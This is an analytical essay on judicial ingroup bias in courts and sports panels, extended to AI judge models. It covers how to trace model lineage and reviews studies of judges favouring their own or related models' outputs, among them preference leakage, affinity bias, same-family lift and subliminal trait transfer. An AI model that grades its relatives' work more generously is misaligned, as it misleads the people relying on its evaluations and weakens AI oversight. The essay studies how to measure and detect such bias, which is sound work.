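How often judges rule for their own group is weak evidence of bias, because the groups may bring different kinds of cases. Israel's small-claims courts avoid this problem because whether an Arab or a Jewish judge hears a claim is effectively random. In *Courts after Conflict*, Shayo and Zussman (2014) summarise their study of claims between an Arab and a Jewish litigant from 2000 to 2004, during the second Palestinian uprising. A claim was about 18 percentage points more likely to succeed before a judge of the plaintiff's ethnicity than before one of the defendant's.

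That is a large effect in courts with a strong norm against discrimination. But the figure can't show which rulings were wrong. It also doesn't show whether Jewish judges, Arab judges or both favoured their own group, because bias on either side would produce the same kind of gap.

The size of the gap depended on the circumstances, so 18 points should not be treated as the usual effect of shared identity. The original paper, *Judicial ingroup bias in the shadow of terrorism*, reports that bias rose strongly with the amount of terrorism near the court in the year before the ruling. Shayo and Zussman found no general decline in bias in cases from 2007 to 2010, after the violence had subsided. In *Conflict and the persistence of ethnic bias* (2017), they add that bias remained higher in places that had seen more violence, apparently not because of the judges' personal experiences.

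Research in Kenya found a smaller effect, and only for defendants. According to *Do Judges Favor Own Ethnicity Gender* (2021), defendants were 5 points more likely to win before a judge of their own ethnicity and 4 points more likely before a judge of their own gender. Plaintiffs did not clearly benefit from either match. The paper suggests that defendants benefit because they begin under suspicion, which brings out judges' sympathy for their own group.

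Judges can also be harsher on their own group. In *Judges, Juveniles, and Ingroup Bias*, Depew, Eren and Mocan studied all the juvenile court cases in one US state from 1996 to 2012, where defendants were randomly assigned to judges. Black and white judges were both more likely to lock up juveniles of their own race, and gave them longer sentences. A rule that presumed favouritism would have got the direction of the bias wrong in that state, although the juveniles would still have had good reason to want a different judge.

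Judges may also pick up bias from one another. *The lifecycle of judicial bias* (Yoresh and Zou, 2026), a study of Indian judges, found that working with biased colleagues lowered a judge's acquittal rate for defendants of other religions by 3.2 points. The effect lasted more than a year. The study concludes that experience and relationships shape judicial bias, so institutions can act to prevent it.

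Shared ethnicity clearly affects some rulings, but it isn't a workable ground for disqualification. A rule disqualifying judges who share an ethnicity with either party would leave almost nobody in Israel to hear a dispute between an Arab and a Jew. It would also treat judges as suspect because of their ethnicity, which the law has good reasons to avoid.

### Compatriots on sports panels

Bias is easier to measure in sports competitions because several judges score the same performance, so researchers can compare the score from an athlete's compatriot with the scores from the rest of the panel. *Nationalism in Winter Sports Judging and Its Lessons for Organizational Decision Making* (Zitzewitz, 2006) found that judges scored athletes from their own countries higher than other judges did. *Does Transparency Reduce Favoritism and Corruption* (Zitzewitz, 2012) reported that the difference in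 figure skating was 0.45 standard deviations, where the standard deviation measures how widely judges' marks for one performance usually spread.

If the marks follow a bell curve, a bias of that size puts a compatriot's mark above the panel's average about two times in three, instead of half the time. One generous mark is therefore very weak evidence about a judge. But the random error in a judge's average shrinks as marks accumulate. After 20 performances the standard error is about 1/√20, or 0.22 standard deviations, so a bias of 0.45 is twice the error and starts to be distinguishable from chance. Zitzewitz puts the number of performances needed at 20 to 25. A litigant in court usually gets a single ruling from a judge, which is one reason to presume bias from a tie rather than demand proof.

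Other sports show smaller effects. *Trimming of extreme votes and favoritism* (Krumer, Otto and Pawlowski, 2026) examined freeski halfpipe, in which skiers perform tricks along a channel of snow and each judge gives a mark out of 100. When every mark counted, judges gave compatriots 0.365 points more than their colleagues did, about a sixth of the usual spread. It also cites estimates of roughly a quarter of the spread in dressage and almost half in figure skating.

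Bias also requires that judges have some discretion. Figure skating later adopted a system that separates a programme's fixed difficulty value from the marks judges give for its quality. Zitzewitz found that having a compatriot on the panel raised the quality marks but did not change the difficulty value or the deductions for obvious faults such as falls. The higher marks are therefore unlikely to come from athletes skating better when a compatriot is watching.

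Colleagues can make the problem worse. Zitzewitz compared the marks that skaters received with and without a compatriot on the panel, and found that the other judges were more generous too when a compatriot was present. He took this as a sign of vote trading, like the alleged deal at the 2002 Olympics in which a French judge backed a Russian pair in return for a Russian vote in another event. The compatriot's own boost was about three times the boost from each colleague. On a panel of nine, if each of the eight colleagues adds 1 unit, the compatriot adds 3:

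compatriot's share = 3 / (3 + 8) ≈ 27%

Most of the advantage therefore came from judges with no national tie to the skater. Deleting the compatriot's mark afterwards would only reduce the skater's boost in a simple average from 1.22 units (11 divided by 9) to 1 unit. Keeping that judge off the panel from the start might do more, but skaters also gained a little from compatriots who were judging other events. These figures support the Supreme Court's refusal in *Williams* to overlook a biased judge's participation just because the other judges agreed.

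Zitzewitz's *How ski jumping gets Olympic judging right* (2014) found the opposite pattern in ski jumping. When a jumper had a compatriot on the panel, the other four judges marked the jumper down very slightly, which cancelled the advantage. But *Nationalistic bias among international experts*, by Krumer, Otto and Pawlowski, used competitions from 2010/11 to 2016/17 and found that compatriots were still biased, with no significant response from the other judges. Relying on a panel to correct its own members would be unwise.

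### Whether judges notice their own bias

Benjamin wrote four opinions explaining why he could sit, and he may have sincerely believed them. Jeffrey Rachlinski and three colleagues tested this kind of confidence in *Does Unconscious Racial Bias Affect Trial Judges?* (2009). They asked 36 judges at a conference to compare their ability to avoid racial prejudice in their decisions with that of the other judges there. Thirty-five placed themselves in the top half, although only 18 could belong there. The group was small, and we can't tell from their answers which judges were wrong, but the results show why a judge's assurance of fairness is weak evidence.

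Some sports judges seem to favour compatriots knowingly. Zitzewitz found that ski-jumping judges showed less national bias at minor competitions, perhaps because they wanted the international federation to pick them for the Olympics. In men's freeski, the bias before the rules changed was 0.635 points in finals and 0.214 in qualifying rounds, though judges might favour compatriots more in a tense final without intending to. In *National bias in international sports judging*, Braeunig (2025) reviews this research and concludes that vote trading is deliberate, while other forms of national bias may be unintentional. Intentional and unintentional bias often produce the same scores, so a rule that required proof of intent would miss bias that does just as much harm to the athlete who loses.

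### Selection, secrecy and trimming

Bias in judging depends heavily on who chooses the judges. Zitzewitz found that ski jumping's international federation selected the least biased judges for events like the Olympics, whereas figure skating's national federations selected the most biased. An interested party that picks the judge can choose one who already leans its way, without asking for a favour. This supports Kennedy's concern about a litigant choosing his own judge, whatever effect Blankenship had on the election.

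Hiding the judges' identities worked less well, with no visible reduction in bias. After the 2002 scandal, the International Skating Union stopped revealing which judge had given which mark, so that a judge could secretly break a promise to trade votes. The change also prevented outsiders from spotting biased judges. The total advantage of having a compatriot on the panel then rose by about 20%. That increase was not statistically significant, but panels had grown at the same time, which should have reduced the advantage.

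Another remedy is to drop the highest and lowest marks before averaging, which statisticians call trimming. Suppose five judges give 88, 89, 90, 91 and 92. The average is 90 with or without trimming. If the judge who gave 89 favours a compatriot and gives 95 instead, the full average rises to 91.2. Trimming removes the 95 but keeps the 92 it would otherwise have dropped, so the trimmed average still rises to 91. A mark of 100 would raise the full average to 92.2 and leave the trimmed one at 91. Trimming limits how much one judge can raise the average, but it removes little of the effect of a moderate bias.

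Trimming might also change how judges behave, because everyone can see whose marks the organisers dropped. Krumer and colleagues compared 29,383 marks from before and after freeski halfpipe began trimming in the 2018/19 season. The bias toward compatriots fell from 0.365 points to 0.125, which was no longer distinguishable from zero. They attribute the fall to trimming. The sport also moved from five judges to six, but they calculate that this could explain at most a 20% fall in bias.

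The evidence is weaker than that conclusion suggests. The fall of 0.24 points has a standard error of 0.168, so its 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 0.57 to a rise of about 0.09. The estimated bias fell clearly in men's finals but barely changed in women's, from 0.477 to 0.468. Freeski also introduced an automatic alert for large gaps between judges' marks shortly afterwards, which makes it harder to attribute the fall to trimming alone.

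When a judge sits alone, there are no other judges' scores to compare or trim, so the parties depend on having the judge removed beforehand or the decision corrected on appeal. In *Monroeville*, the defendant could have had a completely new trial in another Ohio court, which is more than an ordinary appeal offers. The Supreme Court held that this was not enough, because he was entitled to an impartial judge the first time.

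## How closely two models are related, and how to find out

The law can presume bias from a tie only if somebody can establish that the tie exists. No public register records the ties between AI models, and two models can be related in at least seven ways:

| Relation | Example |
|---|---|
| Identical weights | Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 |
| One fine-tuned from the other | Llama 2 and Code Llama, a programming model that Meta made from it |
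| Two descendants of one base model | Code Llama and Vicuna 1.5, a chat model also made from Llama 2 |
| One trained on the other's outputs | DeepSeek-R1 and the small Qwen models that DeepSeek trained on its answers |
| One rewarded by the other | A chat model and the reward model that scored its attempts in training |
| Same series | GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo |
| Same developer only | GPT-4o and the older GPT-3.5 Turbo |

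These relations can overlap. GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo may share far more than a name, but outsiders can't tell how much.

### Counting steps on a tree of weights

The civil-law way of counting degrees works for weights too. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, examined 21 models with the same design as Meta's Llama 7B. Here is part of one family, with each model's distance from Vicuna in brackets:

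```
                  Llama 2 (1)
             /         |          \
       VICUNA     Orca 2 (2)    Code Llama (2)
                                     |
                                Llemma (3)
```

Orca 2 and Code Llama are each two steps from Vicuna, one up to Llama 2 and one back down. Llemma, a mathematics model made from Code Llama, is three steps away. A three-step limit, like the one for a human judge's relatives, would stop Vicuna from judging any of these models.

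But the steps differ greatly in size. A compressed copy of Llama 2 would be one step from the original and behave almost identically. Llemma is two steps from Llama 2, but those steps involved training on 750 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), equal to 37.5% of Llama 2's pretraining. Some models don't fit on a tree because their makers blended the weights of several parents or copied only certain layers. StripedHyena 7B, for instance, has some layers from Mistral 7B and others of its own.

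A more serious problem is that the tree leaves out training on another model's outputs. Vicuna's developers trained it to chat using text from OpenAI's GPT models, but the tree doesn't include those models. Zhu and colleagues count two models as independent if they started from separate random weights, even if one was trained on the other's outputs. That definition suits a dispute over copied weights, but it would allow a judge model to grade a model trained on the judge's own outputs.

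### What happens when a judge grades its own pupil

In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how this tie affects a judge's verdicts. They use "preference leakage" to mean that a judge gives inflated scores to a model trained on data from a generator related to the judge. They distinguish three ways the generator and judge can be related. The two can be the same model, one can inherit from the other (by fine-tuning or by training on its outputs), or they can belong to the same model family.

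In the main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. Li and colleagues then fine-tuned a separate copy of a small "student" model on each set of answers. They used the base versions of two students, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B, because the chat versions might already have learned from other companies' models. The students then competed in pairs on two sets of questions, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0, and the three large models judged the answers.

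A raw win rate would not reveal bias, because one student may simply be better. The preference leakage score therefore compares how two judges rate the same pair of students. For each student, it takes the win rate from the student's own teacher and measures how far that lies above the average of the two judges:

score = ½ × [(own₁ − average₁) / average₁ + (own₂ − average₂) / average₂]

On AlpacaEval, GPT-4o gave its own Mistral student 55.1% of the wins against Gemini's student. Gemini gave GPT-4o's student only 36.8% and its own 63.2%. The averages are 45.95% for GPT-4o's student and 54.05% for Gemini's, so:

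score = ½ × [(55.1 − 45.95) / 45.95 + (63.2 − 54.05) / 54.05] ≈ 18.4%

When the students are about evenly matched and there are no ties, the score roughly equals the gap in percentage points between the two judges' verdicts. It can't show which judge is biased, for the same reason the Israeli court figures couldn't. To investigate, three people compared the students' answers to 100 questions. Gemini favoured its student most and Llama least, relative to the human majority verdicts.

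A close relationship between generator and judge makes bias more likely but does not guarantee it. Averaged over both sets of questions, the GPT-4o and Gemini pair scored 23.6% with Mistral students and 27.9% with Qwen students, and Llama and Gemini scored 16.4% and 21.9%. GPT-4o and Llama showed almost no sign of bias, scoring −0.1% and 1.7%, and neither result on Arena-Hard was distinguishable from zero. Yet each judge in that pair was grading a student it had taught, which is as close as a generator and judge can be. Perhaps the GPT-4o and Llama students wrote so similarly that neither judge had much to prefer, though Li and colleagues did not test this.

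### How the bias weakens with distance

Li and colleagues then varied the relation between the judge and the model that wrote the training answers. To test inheritance, they trained one Mistral model on a judge's answers, trained a second Mistral model on the first one's answers, and had the judge assess the second. To test family relations, they kept GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash as the models that wrote the answers but used related models as judges. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro came from the same series as those models, and GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro came from different series.

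| Judge's relation to the model that wrote the answers | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 28.7% | 18.4% | 23.6% |
| Inheritance, same prompts | 17.8% | 20.7% | 19.3% |
| Inheritance, different prompts | 18.3% | 26.3% | 22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 10.1% | 7.6% | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 3.3% | 2.2% | 2.8% |

The bias is much weaker for models that share a series than for models related by inheritance, on both sets of questions. The order of the top three rows is less certain, because both inheritance scores on AlpacaEval are higher than the same-model score. An extra generation of training on outputs seems to have weakened the bias only slightly, if at all.

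These figures come from a single pair of Mistral students, whose teachers already showed strong leakage. The judges from different series were also older and weaker. They may have been less sensitive to the relevant features of style, so part of the fall to 2.8% may reflect their ability rather than their distance from the generator. The figures support treating a judge's direct students more strictly than models that merely share its brand, but they are too limited to set an exact cut-off.

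The training method also affected the score. In another version of the experiment, the large models only chose the better of two answers written by the student, and Li and colleagues trained the student on those choices. The score fell from 23.6% to 5.2%. This is the closest the study comes to testing a model rewarded by its judge, and it suggests that a judge passes on less of its style through its verdicts than through text it writes. When the generator's answers made up only part of the training data, the bias grew with their share, and the study found no safe threshold.

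The judges did not seem to be favouring students they recognised. When asked whether an answer came from their own student, they did about as well as guessing or worse. The answers did carry traces of the students' teachers, since a small classifier trained for the task could tell the three students apart 82.4% of the time. Rewriting the answers to remove distinctive style cut one pair's score from 17.5% to 9.0%. In a separate test against human verdicts, telling the judge to be impartial did not reduce a measure of its lopsided errors, which went from 17.8 to 18.3. Adjusting the judge's scores with a held-out set of examples lowered that measure to 7.3.

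The effect on a real leaderboard looks small. AlpacaEval 2.0, which uses a version of GPT-4 as judge, ranked three Vicuna models an average of 1.33 positions higher than LMArena did using people's votes. This is weak evidence because it covers only three models and the leaderboards differ in other ways.

Some researchers worry that training data can pass on traits with no visible trace. In "subliminal learning", a teacher model can pass a strong preference for cats to a student trained only on sequences of numbers the teacher wrote. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) warns that harmless-looking data may cause unintended behaviour even after someone has inspected its meaning. But *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) found that the effect depended heavily on the settings of LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights, and disappeared when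 the researchers trained all the weights. Style and format are a much better supported explanation of why a judge favours its students.

### Similarity measured by shared mistakes

Lineage is a proxy for how similar two models' mistakes are, which researchers can also measure directly. Accurate models often agree because both are right, which complicates the measurement. If two models are each right 90% of the time and their mistakes are independent, both will be right on 81% of questions.

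Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, devised a measure called CAPA that removes this expected agreement. For multiple-choice questions with n options and models with accuracies a₁ and a₂, the agreement expected by chance is:

chance = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) / (n − 1)

The first term covers questions that both models get right, and the second covers cases where both happen to pick the same wrong option. CAPA is then the observed agreement above chance, as a share of the most there could be:

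CAPA = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance)

A CAPA score of 0 means two models agree no more than independent models would, and 1 is the maximum. Suppose two models are each 90% accurate on four-option questions and give the same answer 90% of the time. They would agree 81.3% of the time by chance, so their CAPA is about 0.46. Two models with 60% accuracy would agree only 41.3% of the time by chance. If they agree 70% of the time, their CAPA is about 0.49, so they are slightly more alike than the first pair despite agreeing less often.

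The full version of CAPA uses the probability each model gives to every option instead of only its final choice. Two models that split 51 to 49 in opposite directions therefore count as nearly alike. CAPA also treats different wrong answers as disagreement, which an earlier measure did not.

Goel and colleagues used it to study 9 judge models and 39 models being judged, on 8,707 hard questions from many subjects. Each model answered every question twice, once as multiple choice and once as free text. The researchers used the multiple-choice answers to measure the model's accuracy and its similarity to each judge. The judges then marked its free-text answers right or wrong without an answer key. Across the judges, the average correlation between similarity and the score the judge gave was 0.84, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship.

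Part of that correlation arises because accurate models deserve high marks and also resemble capable judges. After Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlation ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 across the nine judges and remained statistically significant for each. In one case, Qwen 2.5 72B marked 71% of the answers from its small relative Qwen 2.5 7B as correct, and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, even though the small Qwen model scored 41% on the multiple-choice version and the Llama model scored 51%.

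Goel and colleagues call this "affinity bias", after the tendency of interviewers to prefer candidates like themselves. Shared errors could produce the same result without favouritism. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found this when they used one model's answers as the key for marking others. Even with no preference for style involved, the marks were too high for models less accurate than the judge, especially those from the same company or with the same architecture.

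Kim and colleagues also estimated how much more often two models make the same mistake when they share a developer or base architecture. For 349 models from a public leaderboard, they measured how often a pair gave the same wrong answer on questions both got wrong. Random guessing would produce a match 12.7% of the time. They estimated a rate of about 40% for a typical pair with neither a developer nor an architecture in common. Sharing a developer added 6.6 percentage points, and sharing a base architecture added 7.6. Unrelated models were therefore about 27 points above chance, nearly twice what the two factors add together.

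The errors of more accurate models were also more similar, even when the models came from different companies. Goel and colleagues found the same trend with CAPA. So as models improve, it may get harder to find an outside judge that makes different errors.

Very high similarity can reveal an undisclosed connection between two models. On another leaderboard, Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. That is about 3,000 questions, so coincidence is unlikely. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two.

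### Tracing descent from the weights

Anyone with the weights of two models can test with great confidence whether they share a common ancestor. Each layer of a model contains thousands of units, and their order is arbitrary as long as each unit keeps its connections. If two models began from separate random weights, the order of their units won't match. Fine-tuning changes the units slightly but leaves them in place, so models fine-tuned from the same base still match.

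Zhu and colleagues use this fact as a test. They find each unit's best match in the other model, then check whether it tends to be the unit with the same number, so that unit 17 matches unit 17. The result is a p-value, the probability of a match at least this strong if the models were independent. The 21 models form 210 pairs, and the test identified all 69 related pairs, with p-values too small for a computer to store in the usual format. It also linked Miqu 70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, to Meta's Llama 2.

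Zhu and colleagues trained two OLMo models on the same data from different random starting weights, and the test found no relation between them. This is useful for a rule about judges because it shows that the test can distinguish models that share an ancestor from models that were only trained on the same data.

A developer could hide a model's origin by shuffling its units after fine-tuning, which would defeat the basic test without changing the model's answers. Zhu and colleagues built a more robust version that compares two sets of signals a developer would have to shuffle together. It doesn't produce exact p-values, but it still separated related from unrelated pairs and identified which layers of Llama 3.1 8B went into the smaller Llama 3.2 3B. Neither version helps an outsider investigate a closed model like GPT-4o, and neither tests for training on another model's outputs.

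### Tracing descent from the answers

A tester who can't see two models' weights has to compare their outputs. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that gives both models thousands of random prompts and counts how often they produce the same next token. Because unrelated models sometimes agree too, the test also compares the suspected derivative with a set of control models. It reports a relation only if the suspected derivative agrees with the suspected parent significantly more often than with any of the controls.

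On more than 600 small models, 90–95% of the relations the test reported were real, and it found 80–90% of those that existed. With more questions, the test found more relatives but also produced more false alarms, because it picked up models that were similar for other reasons. The choice of controls mattered even more. When the test used only four random controls on the more varied of two collections, fewer than 10% of the relations it reported were real.

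*Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) instead looks for inherited mistakes, much as scholars trace copied manuscripts by their errors. The researchers choose 40 multiple-choice questions on which the source model reliably picks a wrong answer that an unrelated model seldom picks. They then put each question to the model suspected of being related to it, with the options in four different orders. On 770 pairs of models, the method found 87.8% of the related pairs while wrongly flagging 1% of the unrelated ones. Nikolić and colleagues' method found 19.4% at the same false-alarm rate. It did poorly because many of the pairs matched a base model with a chat model, and the two receive prompts in different formats.

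A 1% false-alarm rate is less reassuring when a tester checks many models. Suppose an auditor checks a judge against 100 models, of which 5 are related to it. On average, the test should find 4.4 of the 5 and wrongly flag about 1 of the other 95, so roughly 18% of the models it flags would be unrelated. Zhang and colleagues warn against using a score as the sole basis for attribution or enforcement.

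Their method also needs the source model's internal scores for each option, so an outsider would need help from that model's developer. It traces which model's weights another model was built from, but not which models' answers it was trained on. For example, their collection includes a Mistral model trained on answers from DeepSeek-R1, and they count it as a relative of Mistral alone.

### Finding out who taught a model

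A separate group of tests looks for the teacher. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, compare the suspect with an earlier model from the same line, such as the base model it came from. They take text from each candidate teacher and measure how badly each of the two models predicts it:

score = earlier model's prediction error − suspect's prediction error

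The teacher whose text gets the highest score is the one the suspect has moved towards most. The comparison is needed because some teachers' text is easy for any model to predict. In trials with seven real models that had learned from DeepSeek-R1, the method picked R1 out of ten candidates every time. In an experiment with one small student, 32 training examples were enough to identify the teacher.

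It is harder to tell whether any of the candidates taught the suspect at all. A detection threshold set on known cases was right 82.9% of the time for new students of familiar teachers, but only 60.5% when the teacher was new as well. When the researchers removed the real teacher from the list, the test wrongly named another model in 5 of 19 cases with an unfamiliar teacher. The method also needed the teacher's chain of thought. It never identified R1 from final answers alone, which is a severe limitation because developers now commonly hide their models' reasoning.

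The method needs the probabilities that the suspect model assigns to text, which many companies don't provide. *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (2025) proposes a test that needs the student's weights but not the teacher's weights or the training data. Rawat and colleagues add that modern models have learned so much from one another that it is often hard to establish the ground truth needed to check any such test.

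A developer can make its own models easier to trace by watermarking their text, using a secret key to nudge the choice of words. A student model trained on this text picks up a faint trace of the key. In *Watermark Basins*, Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026) test for this trace by comparing the real key with decoys. Among 1,200 student models, they detected 79% with one watermark setting and 45% with another, at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. The trace survived compression and further reinforcement learning, although more fine-tuning on unmarked text could make it harder to find in the student's answers.

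Anthropic has watermarked text from the Claude models it has released since August 2026, so this kind of test could show whether a model was trained on text from one of them. It can't detect training on text from earlier, unmarked models. The developer also controls the watermark key, and may not want to prove the connection when the judge is its own model.

None of these tests checks for the tie between a model and the reward model that scored it in training. That tie can exist even if no weights are copied between the two and the model never receives any text generated by the reward model. The developer's training records may be the only evidence of it, which is a strong argument for requiring developers to disclose a model's lineage.

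## Do judge models favour their relatives?

To tell whether a judge model favours a related candidate, researchers need a separate measure of how good the answers are. Being related doesn't prove favouritism, and the judge may often pick the candidate because its answers are better. Researchers can use unrelated judges, people or questions with known answers, and much of the disagreement between studies comes from which they choose.

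Most of the research measures self-preference, a judge's tendency to rate its own output above equally good output from others. But a judge could favour its own answers without favouring those of its relatives, so a rule about relatives needs evidence of same-family lift, which is how much more support a model gets from a judge in its own family than from judges in other families.

### Comparing judges on the same candidate

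Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, measured same-family lift directly. They took four families of open-weight models (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5) and had each family answer 194 prompts. A judge from each family then compared every pair of answers, once in each order:

194 prompts × 6 pairs × 2 orders × 4 judges = 9,312 judgments

No judge assessed its own answers. The winner of each comparison got one point, and in a tie each side got half a point. A comparison also counted as a tie if the judge picked different winners when the order changed. A judge's support for a family is the average of the points it gave that family. A judge with no preferences would give every family 0.5, and a judge's four averages always add up to 2.

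The obvious way to look for bias is to compare the figures within one judge's row. The Qwen judge gave Qwen 0.620 and the other three families an average of 0.460, a gap of 0.160, so it looks strongly biased. The Yi judge gave Yi 0.497 and the others an average of 0.501, a gap of −0.004, so it looks impartial.

Both impressions are misleading, and a little algebra shows why. Each figure has three parts:

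support from judge j for family c = 0.5 + b(c) + g(j,c)

Here b(c) is how well family c does with the whole panel, and g(j,c) is anything extra that judge j gives it. Both are departures from an average, so the b terms add up to zero over the four families, and the g terms add up to zero along each judge's row and down each candidate's column.

Now take a judge from family f and compare its support for its own family with its average support for the other three. Because the row's departures add up to zero, those of the other three families must add up to −[b(f) + g(f,f)]. The gap is therefore:

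[b(f) + g(f,f)] + ⅓ × [b(f) + g(f,f)] = 4/3 × [b(f) + g(f,f)]

The result still includes the candidate's quality, b(f), so a judge from a strong family looks biased even if it isn't, and real bias can go unnoticed in a judge from a weak family.

Awuni and colleagues instead keep the candidate fixed and compare the judges. Every judge's figure for family f contains the same b(f), so it cancels:

g(f,f) + ⅓ × g(f,f) = 4/3 × g(f,f)

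For Qwen, the other three judges gave an average of 0.544, so the same-family lift is 0.620 − 0.544 = 0.076. For Yi, they gave an average of 0.421, and the lift is also 0.076.

| Family | Support from its own judge | Average from the other judges | Gap within the judge's row | Same-family lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.544 | 0.160 | 0.076 |
| Llama | 0.542 | 0.509 | about 0.06 | 0.034 |
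| Gemma | 0.543 | 0.459 | about 0.06 | 0.084 |
| Yi | 0.497 | 0.421 | −0.004 | 0.076 |

All four lifts are positive, and they average 0.067 (95% confidence interval 0.053 to 0.084). A model that wins half its comparisons when judged by outside models would win about 57% when judged by a model from its own family. That increase is larger than most gaps between neighbours in the top ten of the AlpacaEval 2.0 leaderboard, although the two figures don't measure quite the same thing.

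The gaps within rows also average 0.067, because the quality terms cancel over the four families. The naive method therefore gets the overall amount of bias right but attributes it to the wrong judges. That is a serious fault in evidence for disqualification, which is a decision about a particular judge.

### How secure the estimate is

These judges were not very reliable. They picked a different winner in 55.4% of pairs when the order of the answers changed. The Gemma judge did so in 78.8% of pairs, whereas a judge choosing at random would do so in only half, so Gemma must often have been picking whichever answer came first.

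Counting contradictory verdicts as ties stops this habit from creating a false family preference, but it also dilutes any real one. Among the pairs where the judge picked the same winner both times, the lift was 0.211, about three times the lift across all pairs. Awuni and colleagues don't offer this as a corrected figure, because the consistent pairs are a selected group in which Qwen's verdicts count for more than Gemma's.

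An inaccurate judge can also appear to favour its own family if that family is weak. A Yi judge that chose at random would give Yi 0.5. Since the other judges gave Yi 0.421, the random judge would show a lift of 0.079, slightly more than the real one did. The study's controls adjust for quality and for each judge's average behaviour, but not for how well each judge tells good answers from bad. Random choice can't explain the Qwen result, because it would have lowered Qwen's support to 0.5, whereas the Qwen judge raised it to 0.620. So the evidence of favouritism is stronger for Qwen than for Yi, although their lifts are identical.

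Awuni and colleagues also checked the result against human judgments. Three researchers compared 400 pairs of answers without knowing which models wrote them. One researcher failed the quality criteria set in advance, and the other two agreed on 266 pairs. If relatives' answers had won because they were better, controlling for the human verdicts should have shrunk the family effect. On the 248 pairs with complete data, the coefficient for a shared family changed little, from 0.370 to 0.382. This makes quality a less likely explanation, but the two researchers agreed on only two-thirds of the pairs, so their verdicts are a rough guide to quality and could have missed smaller differences.

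The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Awuni and colleagues analysed the data in 72 ways, and the lift was positive every time but ranged from 0.039 to 0.231. Removing the Qwen judge reduced the lift from 0.067 to 0.037. All four model families date from 2024, and the prompts did not test code or mathematics, where answers are easier to check.

### Text the judge finds predictable

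A language model assigns a probability to every token (piece of text) it reads, so researchers can measure how predictable an answer is to a judge. Awuni and colleagues did this for the first 400 characters of each answer. The average log-probability per token was −0.69 for answers from the judge's own family and −1.38 for the rest. These averages correspond to probabilities of about 50% and 25% for a typical token.

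This familiarity explains much of the lift, at least statistically. With the other controls in place, the odds that a judge supported an answer were about 35% higher if the answer came from its own family. Controlling for predictability as well reduced that figure to about 12%. The corresponding coefficient fell by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116, but remained statistically significant.

The fall does not prove that judges give text higher scores because it is predictable. Shared training could make a relative's answer easier for the judge to predict and independently raise its score, and predictable writing may sometimes be better. Awuni and colleagues did not test this directly by changing an answer's predictability without changing its quality.

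*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) found less support for this explanation. Even among the code outputs they found most predictable, judges wrongly passed their own failures 1.48 times as often as other models' failures. But the study tested self-preference on code, while Awuni and colleagues studied relatives' answers to mostly open-ended prompts, so both results could be right.

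### Another model's equally wrong answer

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) presents the strongest challenge to claims of self-preference. Earlier researchers had counted how often a judge chose its own answer when a rival's was better, which rules out the explanation that the judge's answer deserved to win. But a question the judge answered badly is probably hard for it, so it may also be bad at telling which answer is right. It could therefore pick its own wrong answer often even if who wrote the answer had no effect on its choice.

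Roytburg and colleagues therefore added a control. They first recorded the probability that the judge would choose its own worse answer over the rival's. They then replaced the judge's answer with one from another model that was also worse than the rival's, and asked again:

excess = chance of choosing its own worse answer − chance of choosing another model's worse answer

On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, Llama 3.1 8B showed no detectable bias towards its own wrong answers. It had a 35.5% chance of choosing its own wrong answer and a 35.2% chance of choosing another model's, a difference indistinguishable from zero.

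The study repeated four earlier experiments with this control, using 16 models and 37,448 comparisons. On average, the control accounted for 89.6% of the apparent self-preference. About half of the earlier findings remained statistically significant, and 44% of the experiments showed no bias or a negative one. The abstract can be misread as saying that 89.6% of the self-preference remained, but the introduction and conclusion are clear.

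The 89.6% figure is a share of the judges' wrong choices in their own favour, many of which were ordinary mistakes. It does not mean that every measure of bias is ten times too high. Awuni and colleagues had already subtracted the support from outside judges, so they never treated all of a judge's support for its family as bias.

The larger judges are the most worrying part of the results. On AlpacaEval, Roytburg and colleagues compared Qwen 2.5 judges of six sizes against the same rival, Llama 3.1 70B, and used three unrelated models to decide which answers were worse:

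| Judge | Chance of choosing its own worse answer | Excess over the control |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 48.7% | −0.4 points |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 41.4% | −2.3 points |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 35.8% | 3.3 points |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 24.9% | 9.2 points |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 22.3% | 11.9 points |

The smallest judge's choices were close to random. The 32B judge made far fewer mistakes, but it was about twice as likely to choose a worse answer when that answer was its own (22.3% against 10.4%). Without the control, these judges would rank in almost the reverse order of bias.

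Large judges were not always biased. On MMLU, the excess was 19.3 points for Qwen 2.5 72B and 23.3 for Llama 3.3 70B, but on mathematics problems the Llama judge's excess was −3.8. The Qwen judge's excess in mathematics was 20 points, but that figure is based on only 20 questions because strong models make few mistakes to study.

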